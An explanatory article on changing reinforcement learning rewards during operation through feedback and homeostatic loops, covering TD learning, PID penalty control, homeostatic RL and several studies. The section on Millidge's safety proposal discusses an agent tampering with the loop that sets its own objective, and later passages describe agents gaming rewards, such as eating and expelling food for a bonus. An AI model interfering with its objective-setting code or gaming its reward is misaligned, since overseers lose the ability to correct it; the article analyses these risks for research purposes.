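# Adjusting reinforcement learning objectives during operation with homeostatic and feedback control

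## What it means to adjust a learning agent's objective while it runs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, set by a rule called the reward function. Designers usually write this rule once and don't change it. Some researchers instead put a feedback loop around the agent. The loop measures the agent's behavior or condition, compares the measurement with a target, and changes the reward in response. The idea comes partly from physiology, where a body keeps its temperature and blood sugar near steady levels (homeostasis), and partly from control engineering. Its advocates hope for agents that stop when they have enough of something, and whose goals people can still change after training.

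### A robot that must work and recharge

Suppose a warehouse delivery robot has two states, full battery and low battery, and at each step takes one of two actions, work or recharge. Working always delivers one parcel. If the battery is full, working leaves it low. If the battery is low, working is equally likely to leave it low or make it die, in which case somebody has to carry the robot to the charger, where it starts again with a full battery. Recharging takes one step, delivers nothing and leaves the battery full. The reward is 1 for each parcel, minus a penalty whenever the battery dies.

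The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "recharge when low, otherwise work". A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given state under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a full battery has a value of about 5.26 under the example policy and a low one about 4.74, even though the next step from a low battery earns no reward.

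Temporal-difference learning finds such numbers from experience. After every step the agent takes its old estimate for the state it left and moves it part of the way towards a better-informed one, namely the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state the agent left, s′ the state it reached, r the reward, γ the discount (0.9 in the example) and α the step size. Both estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5. The first delivery gives a reward of 1, so the estimate for a full battery rises to 0.5. The recharge that follows gives no reward, but it leads to a state whose estimate is now 0.5, so the estimate for a low battery rises to 0.225. Over many trips the two estimates rise to 5.26 and 4.74.

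An agent that estimates the value of each action in each state can pick the action with the highest estimate. This agent is model-free because it stores how well actions have turned out but not what they lead to. A model-based agent also learns what each action leads to and calculates values by looking ahead.

Changing the penalty for a dead battery can change the best action when the battery is low. With a penalty of 1, the robot should keep working, which is worth 6.55, compared with 6.21 for recharging. With a penalty of 2, it should recharge, which is worth 4.74, compared with 4.50 for working. The best action switches at a penalty of about 1.53. A model-free robot that learned under the lower penalty still has 6.55 and 6.21 in its table after the change, so it keeps working. It has no quick way to correct these values because its table doesn't show how much of each came from parcels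 and how much from penalties.

### Feedback, and a loop around a learner

A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures 18, an error of 2, and switches the heating on. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and the heating goes off. Engineers call the target the set point, and they call the feedback negative because the adjustment opposes the error. The radiator stays hot after the heating goes off, so the room overshoots the set point. If the delay is long and the adjustment is strong, the temperature can keep swinging above and below the set point.

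To apply this to a learning agent, treat the agent as the room. The agent is then the inner learner, and the mechanism that measures it and changes its objective is the outer loop. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, wrote the design down for an agent that must earn reward while it keeps some cost, such as wear on a robot, under a limit:

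θₖ₊₁ = F(θₖ, λₖ)

yₖ = J_C(π_θₖ)

λₖ = h(y₀, …, yₖ, d)

The first line describes the inner learner, where θ is the policy's adjustable parameters and F is the update the reinforcement learning algorithm makes to them under the current penalty weight λ. The second line defines the measurement y, the expected cost under the current policy. The third line is the outer loop, where a rule h takes the measurements so far and the limit d, and returns the penalty weight. The limit corresponds to a thermostat's set point, and the penalty weight corresponds to the heating. Stooke and colleagues treat F as unknown, much as a thermostat works without a model of how the walls hold heat.

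Suppose the limit is one dead battery in every twenty steps. At a penalty of 1 the robot never recharges, and its battery dies on average once in three steps, so the outer loop raises the penalty. Once the penalty is past 1.53 and the robot has relearned its values, it recharges every time and its battery never dies. Failures are then well under the limit, so the loop lowers the penalty again and the robot goes back to never recharging. Having only two ways of behaving exaggerates the oscillation, but Stooke and colleagues saw cost and penalty oscillate throughout training in a much larger simulated task.

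An outer loop can adjust more than a penalty. It could change the weight on another part of the reward, so that a parcel counts for 0.5 while the loading bay is congested. If the reward depends on keeping the battery near a target charge, the loop could raise that target for a long shift. It could also replace the whole reward, switching the agent from delivering parcels to counting stock. Replacing the reward is the most demanding change because the new reward may depend on things the agent never had reason to learn about, whereas a new weight changes how much familiar things count.

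Adjusting a penalty weight during operation can also be described as leaving the objective unchanged. If the weight follows a known rule, a designer can add its current value to the state and write a single fixed reward function over the enlarged state. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) consider this approach for hunger and thirst in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*. In theory it guarantees that learning reaches the best policy, but they argue that the number of combined states makes learning nearly impossible in practice unless the learner exploits the structure of the problem. Whether to call the objective fixed or changing is partly a matter of taste, but under either description it matters whether the agent can observe the current weight and whether its actions can change it. An agent that learns over the enlarged state can learn how its own behaviour affects its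 penalty.

### Three meanings of "while it runs"

The mildest form of adjustment happens between training updates, as in the work of Stooke and colleagues. The agent gathers experience, the algorithm improves the policy a little, the feedback loop resets the penalty weight, and the cycle repeats. The adjustment can stop when training ends, leaving an ordinary fixed policy. The agent only has to keep learning fast enough to follow the weight. However, the convergence proofs for the older methods rely on the penalty changing more slowly than the policy, so, as Stooke and colleagues point out, the agent may go through many policies that break the rules before the penalty takes full effect.

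An agent's objective can also be adjusted while the agent continues to learn in use. Kompella, Kazerounian and Schmidhuber, in *An Anti-Hebbian Learning Rule to Represent Drive Motivations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent with several drives. Its reward for a stimulus depends on how well that stimulus satisfies the currently active drive, and temporal-difference updates keep changing its policy. Such an agent has to keep exploring while it does its job, and after each change in objective it acts for a while on out-of-date values. The warehouse robot would have to run its battery flat at least once more before it lowered its estimate of the value of working on a low battery. This may be tolerable if the objective changes once a month, but if it changes as often as hunger does, the agent would spend much of its time acting on out-of-date values.

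Adjusting the objective is hardest when a trained agent's parameters are fixed, because the agent must already have everything it needs to respond to a new objective. It may take the objective's current weights as input, provided that training covered enough different weights. It may also store its value estimates in separate parts that a designer can recombine, or plan with a model of its environment.

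Keramati and Gutkin draw the same contrast for animals. When an animal's internal state shifts, a model-based system only has to update the value of each outcome. A habit system, which they take to be model-free, stores values that are no longer linked to particular outcomes. Experiments in which researchers devalue a food after training show that habits do not adjust without new learning. The best approximation they offer for habits is to scale all the stored values by one common factor as need grows. In a hungry animal, this scaling energises water-seeking as much as food-seeking and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

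### Where the idea comes from

The two-loop design is older than reinforcement learning. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine made of four connected bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force. Each unit carried a magnet, which the machine had to return to its central position after a disturbance. Ashby called such a machine "ultrastable", and his definition, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, describes two feedbacks. A fast one runs between the environment and the part of the system that reacts to it. A second, much slower and intermittent, changes the parameters of the reacting part only when certain variables leave their permitted range. Lecture slides by Di Paolo (2006) add that the system has adapted if the whole then finds a new equilibrium.

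Ashby's slow loop acted on behaviour directly, without a reward, and tried new parameters at random. In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida (2018) argued that this random search kept the homeostat from scaling. He restated the machine's aim as maximising the probability of surviving over many steps and replaced the random search with reinforcement learning. His agents learned to eat food and avoid poison from a single reward he derived from that aim.

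Konidaris and Barto (2006) had earlier taken a similar approach in robotics. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, they represented a robot's conflicting goals as drives whose priorities adapt during its lifetime. In Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 theory, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces a drive, which measures how far the body's internal variables are from their set points. A food pellet is therefore worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. In a longer version, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proved mathematically that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent under this definition.

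The 2020 work on penalty weights came from engineering and had the narrower purpose of keeping an agent within a cost limit while it trains. Stooke and colleagues noticed that the standard penalty update reacts only to accumulated error. They added terms for the present error and its rate of change, making the update a PID controller, and reported the best results up to then on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards.

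### Millidge's proposal

Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience, turned these ideas into a proposal for AI safety in blog posts from 2022 and 2023. In the later one, *Hedonic loops taming RL*, he suggests wrapping reinforcement learners in homeostatic loops that change what the agent pursues at run time, without retraining. The loops could limit how hard the agent optimises, restrain it when it is very uncertain about its reward, and let people correct a reward that turns out to be wrong. He also expects an agent that seeks enough of something to have less reason to gather power than one that seeks as much as possible, at least where enough is easy to reach.

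Millidge cites animals as evidence that such agents are possible. What an animal wants changes throughout the day, and a few fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus control these changes in a far larger learned system. He argues that planning in the cortex cannot fully explain this, because insects have feedback loops like these but no cortex. He concludes that some simple model-free algorithm must allow goals to change without retraining. He also cites experiments by Morrison and Berridge in which animals deprived of salt for the first time sought out salty water they had previously disliked.

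I would not lean on the salt result — 

it fits more than one explanation. In the discussion under the forum copy of the post, *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, one commenter puts it down to model-based imagination of how the salt would taste, while Millidge thinks a model-free system below the cortex more likely. The argument from insects carries more weight, though it depends on his claim that they act entirely by model-free learning. Biology may not supply a ready-made thermostat either. Steven Byrnes, in *Re SMTM*, objects that feedback is a broader thing than a set point with a comparator. Body fat illustrates the point: when fat cells are few they release little of the hormone leptin, low leptin excites neurons that make the animal hungry, and the animal eats and regains fat, although no component obviously stores a target or subtracts anything from it.

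Millidge says that current model-free methods lack the property he wants and that the evidence at large scale is speculative. He proposes learning a separate value function for each component of the reward (a reward basis) and recombining these functions as the weights change. If neither this nor a similar method works, the agent cannot adapt as the loop changes the weights, and it has the same problem as the warehouse robot with its outdated table.

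Even if the agent can adapt as its objective changes, the feedback loop adjusting that objective must be stable. Animals are a doubtful guide because evolution had a very long time to tune their feedback loops. A designer has to choose how strongly and quickly each weight in the objective responds, probably for several weights at once, and the agent's behaviour may change abruptly at a threshold.

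An agent might also interfere with the loop that adjusts its objective. Millidge observes that people rarely fight their basic drives, and that when they do, they tend to get around the loop, as people with bulimia do when they vomit after eating. He also suspects that many people would remove the loops if they could, to have pleasure without building up tolerance to it. People can't easily access their own hypothalamus, but a software agent may run on the same machine as the code that sets its penalty. A commenter on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* doubts that flexible goals help once an agent has real autonomy, since changing its goal is useful only to somebody who still controls it. Another disputes that agents which settle for enough are safe from power-seeking in theory, but doubts that the formal argument applies to the real-world policies people describe as settling for enough.

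## Learning and adjusting when the environment cannot be differentiated

Most neural networks learn by following a gradient. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This calculation works backwards through every step that produced the error, so each step must be a differentiable formula. Games, web pages and people have no such formula available, and neither does a video encoder, which takes whole-number settings and runs them through code with many branches. The agent sees the result of its action, but not how a slightly different action would have changed that result.

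Delayed consequences add a second difficulty. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to choose how heavily to compress each frame of a video under a limit on total size. If the video opens with a person talking and ends with fast sport, using too much data on the opening leaves too little for the end, many frames later. Part of Millidge's reason for putting reinforcement learning inside a feedback loop, in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, is that reinforcement learning can cope with both difficulties.

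### The policy gradient

The solution is to let the agent choose at random and adjust the probabilities. Call one complete run of the agent an episode, τ, made up of states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …. Its probability is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) ⋯

Here π is the policy, which depends on the parameters θ, and P is the environment's unknown rule for what happens next. If R(τ) is the total reward of an episode, the expected reward J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. Changing θ makes some episodes more likely and others less, but it doesn't change the reward of any given episode, so the slope of J is the sum of ∇p(τ)R(τ). Nobody can add this up over every possible episode. However, ∇p equals p∇log p, which turns the sum into an average over episodes that the agent actually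 experiences:

∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The terms for the starting state and for P don't contain θ, so their slope is zero and they drop out:

∇J = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The agent therefore needs only its own choice probabilities and the reward it received. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so each term can leave them out. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) starts from this version, which researchers call REINFORCE.

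In a simple example, an agent chooses between A and B and has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A. It currently chooses each with probability 0.5. A earns 1 and B earns 0, so the expected reward is the probability p of choosing A, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), or 0.25. The agent can find this slope without knowing the reward rule. It multiplies each reward by the slope of log π, the log-probability of the action it chose, and averages the results. The slope of log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the product is 0.5 after A and 0 after B. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.25.

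Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the choice the same but changes the samples to 5.5 and −5. They still average 0.25, but the agent needs more than four hundred of them before the standard error falls to 0.25. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes this noise. With the original rewards and their average, 0.5, as the baseline, the sample is 0.25 after either choice. The baseline doesn't shift the average sample because the slopes of log π average zero. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues generate several replies to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (2024).

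### Why long episodes are noisy

Suppose the agent makes the same choice a hundred times in an episode, with a separate parameter for each choice, and learns only the total reward. The slope for the first choice is still 0.25, but the estimate multiplies a term for that choice by the total reward, which includes about 50 points from the other choices. The standard deviation of an estimate from one episode is 0.25 with one choice, 2.6 with ten and 25 with a hundred. With a hundred choices, it takes about 10,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to the size of the slope. Subtracting a baseline of 50 from the total reward reduces this to 99 episodes.

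The agent can do better by using a value function to score each choice by its temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the change in estimated value (this example has no discounting). The 99 later choices are worth the same whatever the agent does first, so if the value estimates are perfect, they cancel out and every sample is again exactly 0.25. Errors in learned estimates carry over into the slope, which is why a reward that changes during learning causes problems.

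### A weight acts only through further learning

An outer loop that adjusts a reward weight has a harder problem than the agent. An action changes the world directly, while a weight changes it only by changing what the agent learns. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients, as *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* points out for REINFORCE:

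∇J = w₁∇J₁ + w₂∇J₂ + …

Changing a weight in the objective affects the next policy update but not current behaviour, and the control loop measures the result of many such updates. The measured result may also have no useful slope with respect to the weight. Once the warehouse robot has finished learning, its battery dies equally often at penalties of 1.0 and 1.4, so the slope measured at 1.4 would be zero, even though the battery never dies at penalties above about 1.53.

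Feedback needs only the direction of an adjustment's effect, not its slope. For example, it is enough to know that a higher penalty tends to mean fewer dead batteries. If the first correction is too small, the next measurement still shows an error and the loop corrects again. The loop must still give the learner time to respond. *JudgePanel* (2026) presents a method for training a language model to grade answers. The method changes its reward weights only at intervals, so that the policy can first learn from the current ones, and makes larger corrections when a reward is further from its target.

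If nobody knows the direction, the loop can try different weights and keep what works. A bandit algorithm does this by choosing repeatedly among a few options, favouring those that have paid off but still sampling the rest. The DynaOpt method of Min and colleagues uses one while training a language model to write a counselor's replies. Three rewards score how well a reply reflects what the client said, how fluent it is and how coherent it is. The bandit has four options, which are to raise one of the three weights or to do nothing. It picks option i with probability

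p(i) = (1 − ε) · aᵢ / Σaⱼ + ε/4

where aᵢ grows with the option's past success and ε sets how much of the choice is random. After a stretch of training, the program scores the model's replies to a separate set of prompts and credits the improvement to the option it last picked. It gives the three rewards equal weight in this test, so a change of weights can't raise the score without a change in the replies. In automatic and human evaluations, Min and colleagues found that DynaOpt did better than simpler methods and than an earlier bandit that trained on one reward at a time. The credit is rough, though, because some of the improvement after each choice comes from what the model learned under earlier weights.

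Population-based training trains a group of agents at once, each with different reward parameters, and selects the best performers. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, object that this takes a lot of computation because it discards earlier results. They instead give earlier results to a language model.

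### A language model and an expert tune a racing car

In the racing study, the agent had to complete laps quickly without leaving the track. Its reward had weighted components for speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track. OpenAI's o3 model proposed weights from a description of the task. The researchers trained an agent with those weights until it stopped improving, ran 50 test laps for each of five random seeds, and gave o3 the statistics and all earlier weights for its next proposal. This automates a practice that *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes as ordinary in reward design, in which people keep adjusting the reward until the agent behaves acceptably.

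With o3's first weights, the car completed 12.4% of its laps. Completion rose to 73.6% after one round of feedback, fell to 62.0% in the second, and peaked at 80.4% after the fifth. A human expert who worked from the same written summaries started at 0%, because the car ran out of time on nearly every lap, and reached 93.6% by the fourth round. Average lap times at the two peaks were almost identical, at 855 and 850 steps.

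The expert then raised the off-road penalty from 50 to 100, and success fell to 26.0%. The car left the road on 22.0% of laps, up from 6.4%, and ran out of time on 52.0%. A feedback loop designed to raise the penalty when the car left the road too often would have raised it again. The reversal may be partly due to chance, since success at the higher penalty varied greatly between seeds (a standard deviation of 43 percentage points). But it shows why a designer should check the direction of an effect over the whole range a loop can reach. Search is safer in this respect because the expert could go back to 50.

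Afonso and colleagues tested one task and call their results preliminary. Each tuner needed six complete training runs. That may be practical for a game studio that wants to retune its drivers after changing a track, but the method doesn't adjust an agent during operation.

### Differentiating the learner instead of the world

The learner's own update is a formula, even though the environment isn't. Meta-gradient methods use this. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general calculation, in which an inner step updates the policy under the current coefficient, an outer loss scores the updated policy on other data, and the chain rule connects the score to the coefficient. Applied to a reward weight, with a policy-gradient step of size η, the new parameters are

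θ′ = θ + η(w₁∇J₁ + w₂∇J₂ + …)

and the effect of a weight on the measured outcome U is

dU/dwᵢ = η ∇Jᵢ(θ) · ∇U(θ′)

The dot is an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A weight should therefore rise if learning from its component moves the policy towards a better outcome. The agent can estimate both gradients from samples, without differentiating through the environment.

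In the two-action example, suppose a component rewards A, the outcome also improves with A, and η is 0.1. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.00625. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 would change the probability of A after one update from 0.5 to about 0.506. The effect is small because it covers a single update. Looking only one update ahead is also the method's main weakness, since a component such as an exploration bonus may seem useless after one update but improve the outcome after hundreds.

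Looking only one step ahead at least takes little computation. *AMFT* (2025) uses this one-step approximation to balance imitation against exploration when training a language model. Each adjustment needs three gradient calculations, two of which the ordinary update already performs. The result is noisy because it multiplies two estimates together. The estimates should come from separate samples, because noise they share can be mistaken for agreement between them.

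The choice of approach depends mostly on what the designer knows. If the target level and the direction of adjustment are reliably known, I would start with feedback, because it adds almost no computation to training. Search makes sense when trials take little time or computation, or when the direction is unclear. Meta-gradients make sense when the designer has access to the learner's code and the effects appear quickly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) rates the extra training computation as high for methods that optimise the reward in an outer loop and very high for methods built on large pretrained models, though these ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

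### What a changed reward does to a learner

After the objective's weights change, the harm from out-of-date value estimates depends on how the algorithm uses them. If they serve only as a baseline, the gradient estimate becomes noisier but stays correct on average. Using them to estimate the next state's value biases the gradient, and the agent may keep learning in the wrong direction until the estimates adjust to the new weights.

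Many algorithms also store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers a parcel and its battery dies. At a penalty of 1, the program stores a reward of 0. When the penalty rises to 2, the same event should count as −1. A program that stored only the total can't distinguish this event from an uneventful recharge. If it stored the parcel and the dead battery separately, it can recalculate every old reward under the new weights. If the reward is a learned model that people's ratings keep updating, as in the online version of Kharyal and colleagues' method, recalculating old rewards means running the latest model over the whole buffer.

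Relabelling is harder for bonuses that designers add to speed up learning. A common kind gives each state a score and, at each move, gives the agent a bonus equal to the change in score. Over an episode these bonuses cancel, except for the starting state's score, so they don't change which policy is best. If the scores change and the program updates the score of the state the agent reached but not that of the state it left, the bonuses no longer cancel and the agent may learn to pursue them.

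Bahrpeyma argues that no way of storing such experience solves every problem. If the agent keeps the original bonuses, it learns from a mixture of old and new rewards. Recalculating both scores keeps each step consistent, but the values the agent is trying to learn shift with every revision. Revising the bonus rarely and emptying the buffer each time nearly solves both problems, but wastes experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best in practice. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience avoid the storage problem but still must learn values that keep changing.

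A new weight also takes time to change the agent's behaviour, so a loop that measures too soon corrects twice for the same error. The racing study avoided this by fully training each agent before measuring it, but that takes too long when the loop is adjusting a working agent.

### Video compression and tutoring

In the video-compression work, by researchers at DeepMind and Google, the agent set a whole number from 0 to 255 for each frame, with lower numbers giving a better picture and a bigger file. It used MuZero, an algorithm that works without the missing gradient by learning its own model of how the encoder responds and searching ahead in that model. Mandhane and colleagues first tried an adjustable penalty for exceeding the size limit but found it hard to tune. The resulting agent did not keep to the limit or deliver good quality reliably enough to be a reasonable solution. No single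 penalty suited every video and limit, so each combination would have needed its own.

They replaced the penalty with a comparison between the agent and its past performance. For each combination of video and size limit, the program kept moving averages of the agent's picture quality and of how far it overshot the limit. If both the new attempt and the average were within the limit, the agent earned 1 for better quality than the average and −1 for worse. Otherwise, it earned 1 for a smaller overshoot than the average and −1 for a larger one, regardless of quality. Suppose the limit is 512 kilobits per second and the agent has averaged 530. An attempt at 520 earns 1 even if the picture is worse. Once the average is down to 505, an attempt at 515 earns −1 even if the picture is better.

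The standard therefore rises as the agent improves, and nobody has to set a weight. In tests on 3,062 five-second clips, the agent needed 4.72% less data than the encoder's standard controller for the same measured quality. A variant that was also rewarded for saving data needed 6.28% less. The basic agent exceeded the limit on 20.34% of test cases, compared with 64.00% for the standard controller. When quality was measured with VMAF, a measure of perceived quality that was not part of the reward, the saving fell to 0.53% for the basic agent and 1.88% for the variant.

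One drawback of this design is that the program stores each result as 1 or −1 for later learning, so a 1 that the agent earned against a weak early average may describe an attempt that would now earn −1. Another is that the agent has to encode each video several times at each limit before the average is useful. With 20,000 training videos and five limits, there are 100,000 averages to maintain. The adjustment all happened during training, and the agent under test was a fixed policy.

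A more recent system adjusts its reward weights while people use it. Yuh and Jain (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, taught 40 people to land a simulated drone. Before each tutored attempt, the system chose whether to help with the controls and whether to give negative, neutral or positive feedback. Its reward combined three goals: keeping the learner's confidence in line with their performance, keeping their workload appropriate, and moving them to a higher skill level. After each phase of ten attempts, it raised the weight of whichever goal the learner was furthest from meeting.

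Ten attempts are far too few for trial-and-error learning, and a tutor that experiments freely could harm the person it is teaching. Yuh and Jain therefore first fitted a model of how learners respond, then used it to recalculate the whole policy after each change of weights. This avoids out-of-date values as long as the model describes the learner accurately.

The researchers' update rule is more abrupt than it looks. Suppose a learner scores 70 out of 100 and reports confidence of 50 and workload of 40. The rule squares the gaps, which gives 400 for confidence, 100 for workload and 225 for skill (leaving out a term for erratic scores). It then applies an exponential function, which, with the published settings, gives confidence practically all of the target weight. The researchers found that the resulting weights formed three clusters, each favouring one goal. They took this as a sign that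 the system had picked up differences between learners, but the rule would tend to produce such clusters anyway.

The study had no comparison group with fixed weights, so it doesn't show that changing the weights helped anyone. Learners whose weights stayed on workload finished with an average of 934 points out of 1,000, while those whose weights stayed on skill finished with 652. But the system gave weight to skill because those learners were scoring badly, so the gap may reflect which learners were struggling rather than any effect of the tutor. Improvement from the first attempts to the last did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuh and Jain interpret the general lack of differences as a sign that everyone benefited, but the same result would be expected if nobody had benefited.

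## Stating the goal as a level to be kept

Yuh and Jain's drone tutor measured how far a learner was from each goal and used the gaps to set its reward weights. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, the theory of Keramati and Gutkin, builds the gap into the reward itself. A drive function D combines the distances of all the internal variables from their set points into one number, which is zero when every variable is where it should be. The reward for an event is the drop in drive that it causes:

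r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Here h is the level before the event and k is the amount the event adds. An event that moves a variable away from its set point has a negative reward.

### One variable

If the amount of food in the body has a set point of 10 and the drive is the squared distance from that point, the drive at level 4 is 36. One unit of food raises the level to 5 and lowers the drive to 25, so the unit is worth 11. The same unit is worth 1 at level 9 and −1 at level 10, because there it pushes the level past the set point.

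Squaring the distance also makes the agent cautious. At level 4, two units for certain are worth 20, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 16 on average. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average supply of food, and it learned to prefer the less risky one.

A designer can shift the set point by accident. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a constant bonus T to its reward, and show that under a squared drive the agent then acts as if its set point were higher by T/(2k), where k is the portion size. With a bonus of 3 and portions of one unit, the agent in the example acts as if its set point were 11.5 instead of 10. An engineered agent would also overshoot if another part of its reward were tied to the action that restores the level. If the agent could also expel food it had eaten, it would gain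 about 3 points each time it ate a unit and expelled it, since the changes in drive cancel and the bonus remains.

### Why seeking reward keeps the level steady

An agent that earns more from food when it is hungry might seem to have a reason to go hungry. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it doesn't, provided it discounts later rewards. Write D₀ for the starting drive, D₁, D₂, … for the drive after each step and γ for the discount. The discounted sum of rewards is

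(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once where a step ends and once where the next begins. D₁, for example, appears as −D₁ and as γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the policy that maximizes reward also minimizes the discounted sum of later drives. The published proof covers paths that end at the set point, where the last drive is zero. A path that stops elsewhere after w steps has an extra term, −γʷD_w, which approaches zero as w grows if the drive stays bounded.

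Here are three routes from level 8 to the set point:

| Levels | Drive after each step | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, no discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 9, 10 | 1, 0 | 3.90 | 4 |
| 8, 8, 9, 10 | 4, 1, 0 | 3.51 | 4 |
| 8, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 2.66 | 4 |

Without discounting, the drives between the first and the last cancel, so an agent that nearly starves along the way scores as well as one that eats at once. The reward then works like the self-cancelling bonuses that designers add to speed up learning. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions this connection.

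Keramati and Gutkin offer the result as an explanation of why animals discount the future at all, but it works only if the brain rewards changes in drive. An agent penalized at every step by the amount of its drive would prefer the first route without discounting. The penalty would also separate the routes more clearly for a patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, drive reduction gives the first two routes returns of 3.99 and 3.95, and noisy value estimates could easily hide that difference. The advantage of drive reduction is that the agent receives the whole reward for a meal when it eats.

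In a real body, though, even that reward would come too late, because digestion takes hours. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate how much their drive will fall. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but did not learn to peck one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. The proof holds only if such estimates are right on average. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so it produces a reward without reducing any need. An artificial agent that relied on predicted effects could make the same mistake.

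Because the sum covers all later drives, the agent can learn to act before there is any error, which a thermostat can't do. In an example from Keramati and Gutkin, a cue warns an animal that its temperature is about to drop, so it can shiver beforehand. With a discount close to 1, the best response is to warm up by half the expected drop. For a 2-degree drop, the body is first 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, so the squared errors add up to 2 instead of 4. Rats responded in a similar way when a cue preceded daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days, and when the cue came without the injection on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal.

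Learning by trial and error is dangerous when an error can be fatal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point, knew nothing about its actions and moved one unit at a time. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point, and among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. An agent that wanders outwards at random soon takes a step back, and by then it has learned that the outward step is punished. This protection depends on small, reversible steps, so it would not help the warehouse robot, whose battery can die in a single move.

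### Needs that return

In the original model the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that had reached its set point could stop acting permanently. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, criticise this and let the state change continuously through the body's own processes, the agent's actions, the passage of time and chance. The agent tries to minimise its discounted drive over the rest of its life, and the discount depends on elapsed time instead of the number of actions. It also tires and must sometimes rest. It starts without knowing how its body or its surroundings work, and learns both with neural networks. Laurencon and colleagues show that the equivalence between reward and stability still holds, and report that the simulated agent learned behaviour that helped it survive.

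Because of drift, it is important that the reward count rises in drive as well as drops. Suppose hunger grows by one unit an hour and the designer rewards only the drop in drive at each meal. An agent that eats one unit every hour, always at a deficit of 1, earns 6 points in six hours. An agent that fasts for six hours and then eats six units earns 36. If the reward also includes the rise in drive between meals, both agents total zero before discounting, and discounting favours the one that eats regularly. An outer loop that raises the weight of a neglected task could create the same incentive to fast. Unless neglect is penalised, the agent can gain reward by waiting for the weight to rise.

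### Several needs at once

With more than one variable, Keramati and Gutkin raise each deviation to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root:

D = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If n is 4 and m is 2, a single need has the same squared drive as before, but several needs affect one another. An agent that is six units short of food and not thirsty values a unit of food at 11. If it is also eight units short of water, the unit of food is worth only 4.7, while a unit of water is worth 12.6. Similarly, severe thirst weakens animals' learned responses for food.

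This requires n > m > 1. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin printed n and m the other way round, which would make food worth more to a nearly full animal than to a starving one. If the designer simply adds the squared deviations, a unit of food is worth 11 no matter how thirsty the agent is.

A designer who uses set points still has to choose weights, because each variable's unit of measurement acts as one. Measuring water in units half as large doubles its deviation and, with the exponent n at 4, multiplies its term in the sum by 16.

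Internal variables may also depend on each other. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise to help fight an infection. The temperature error grows for a while, but the total error over the illness is smaller than it would be without the fever. Anyone monitoring such an agent should therefore be careful about treating a growing error as a fault.

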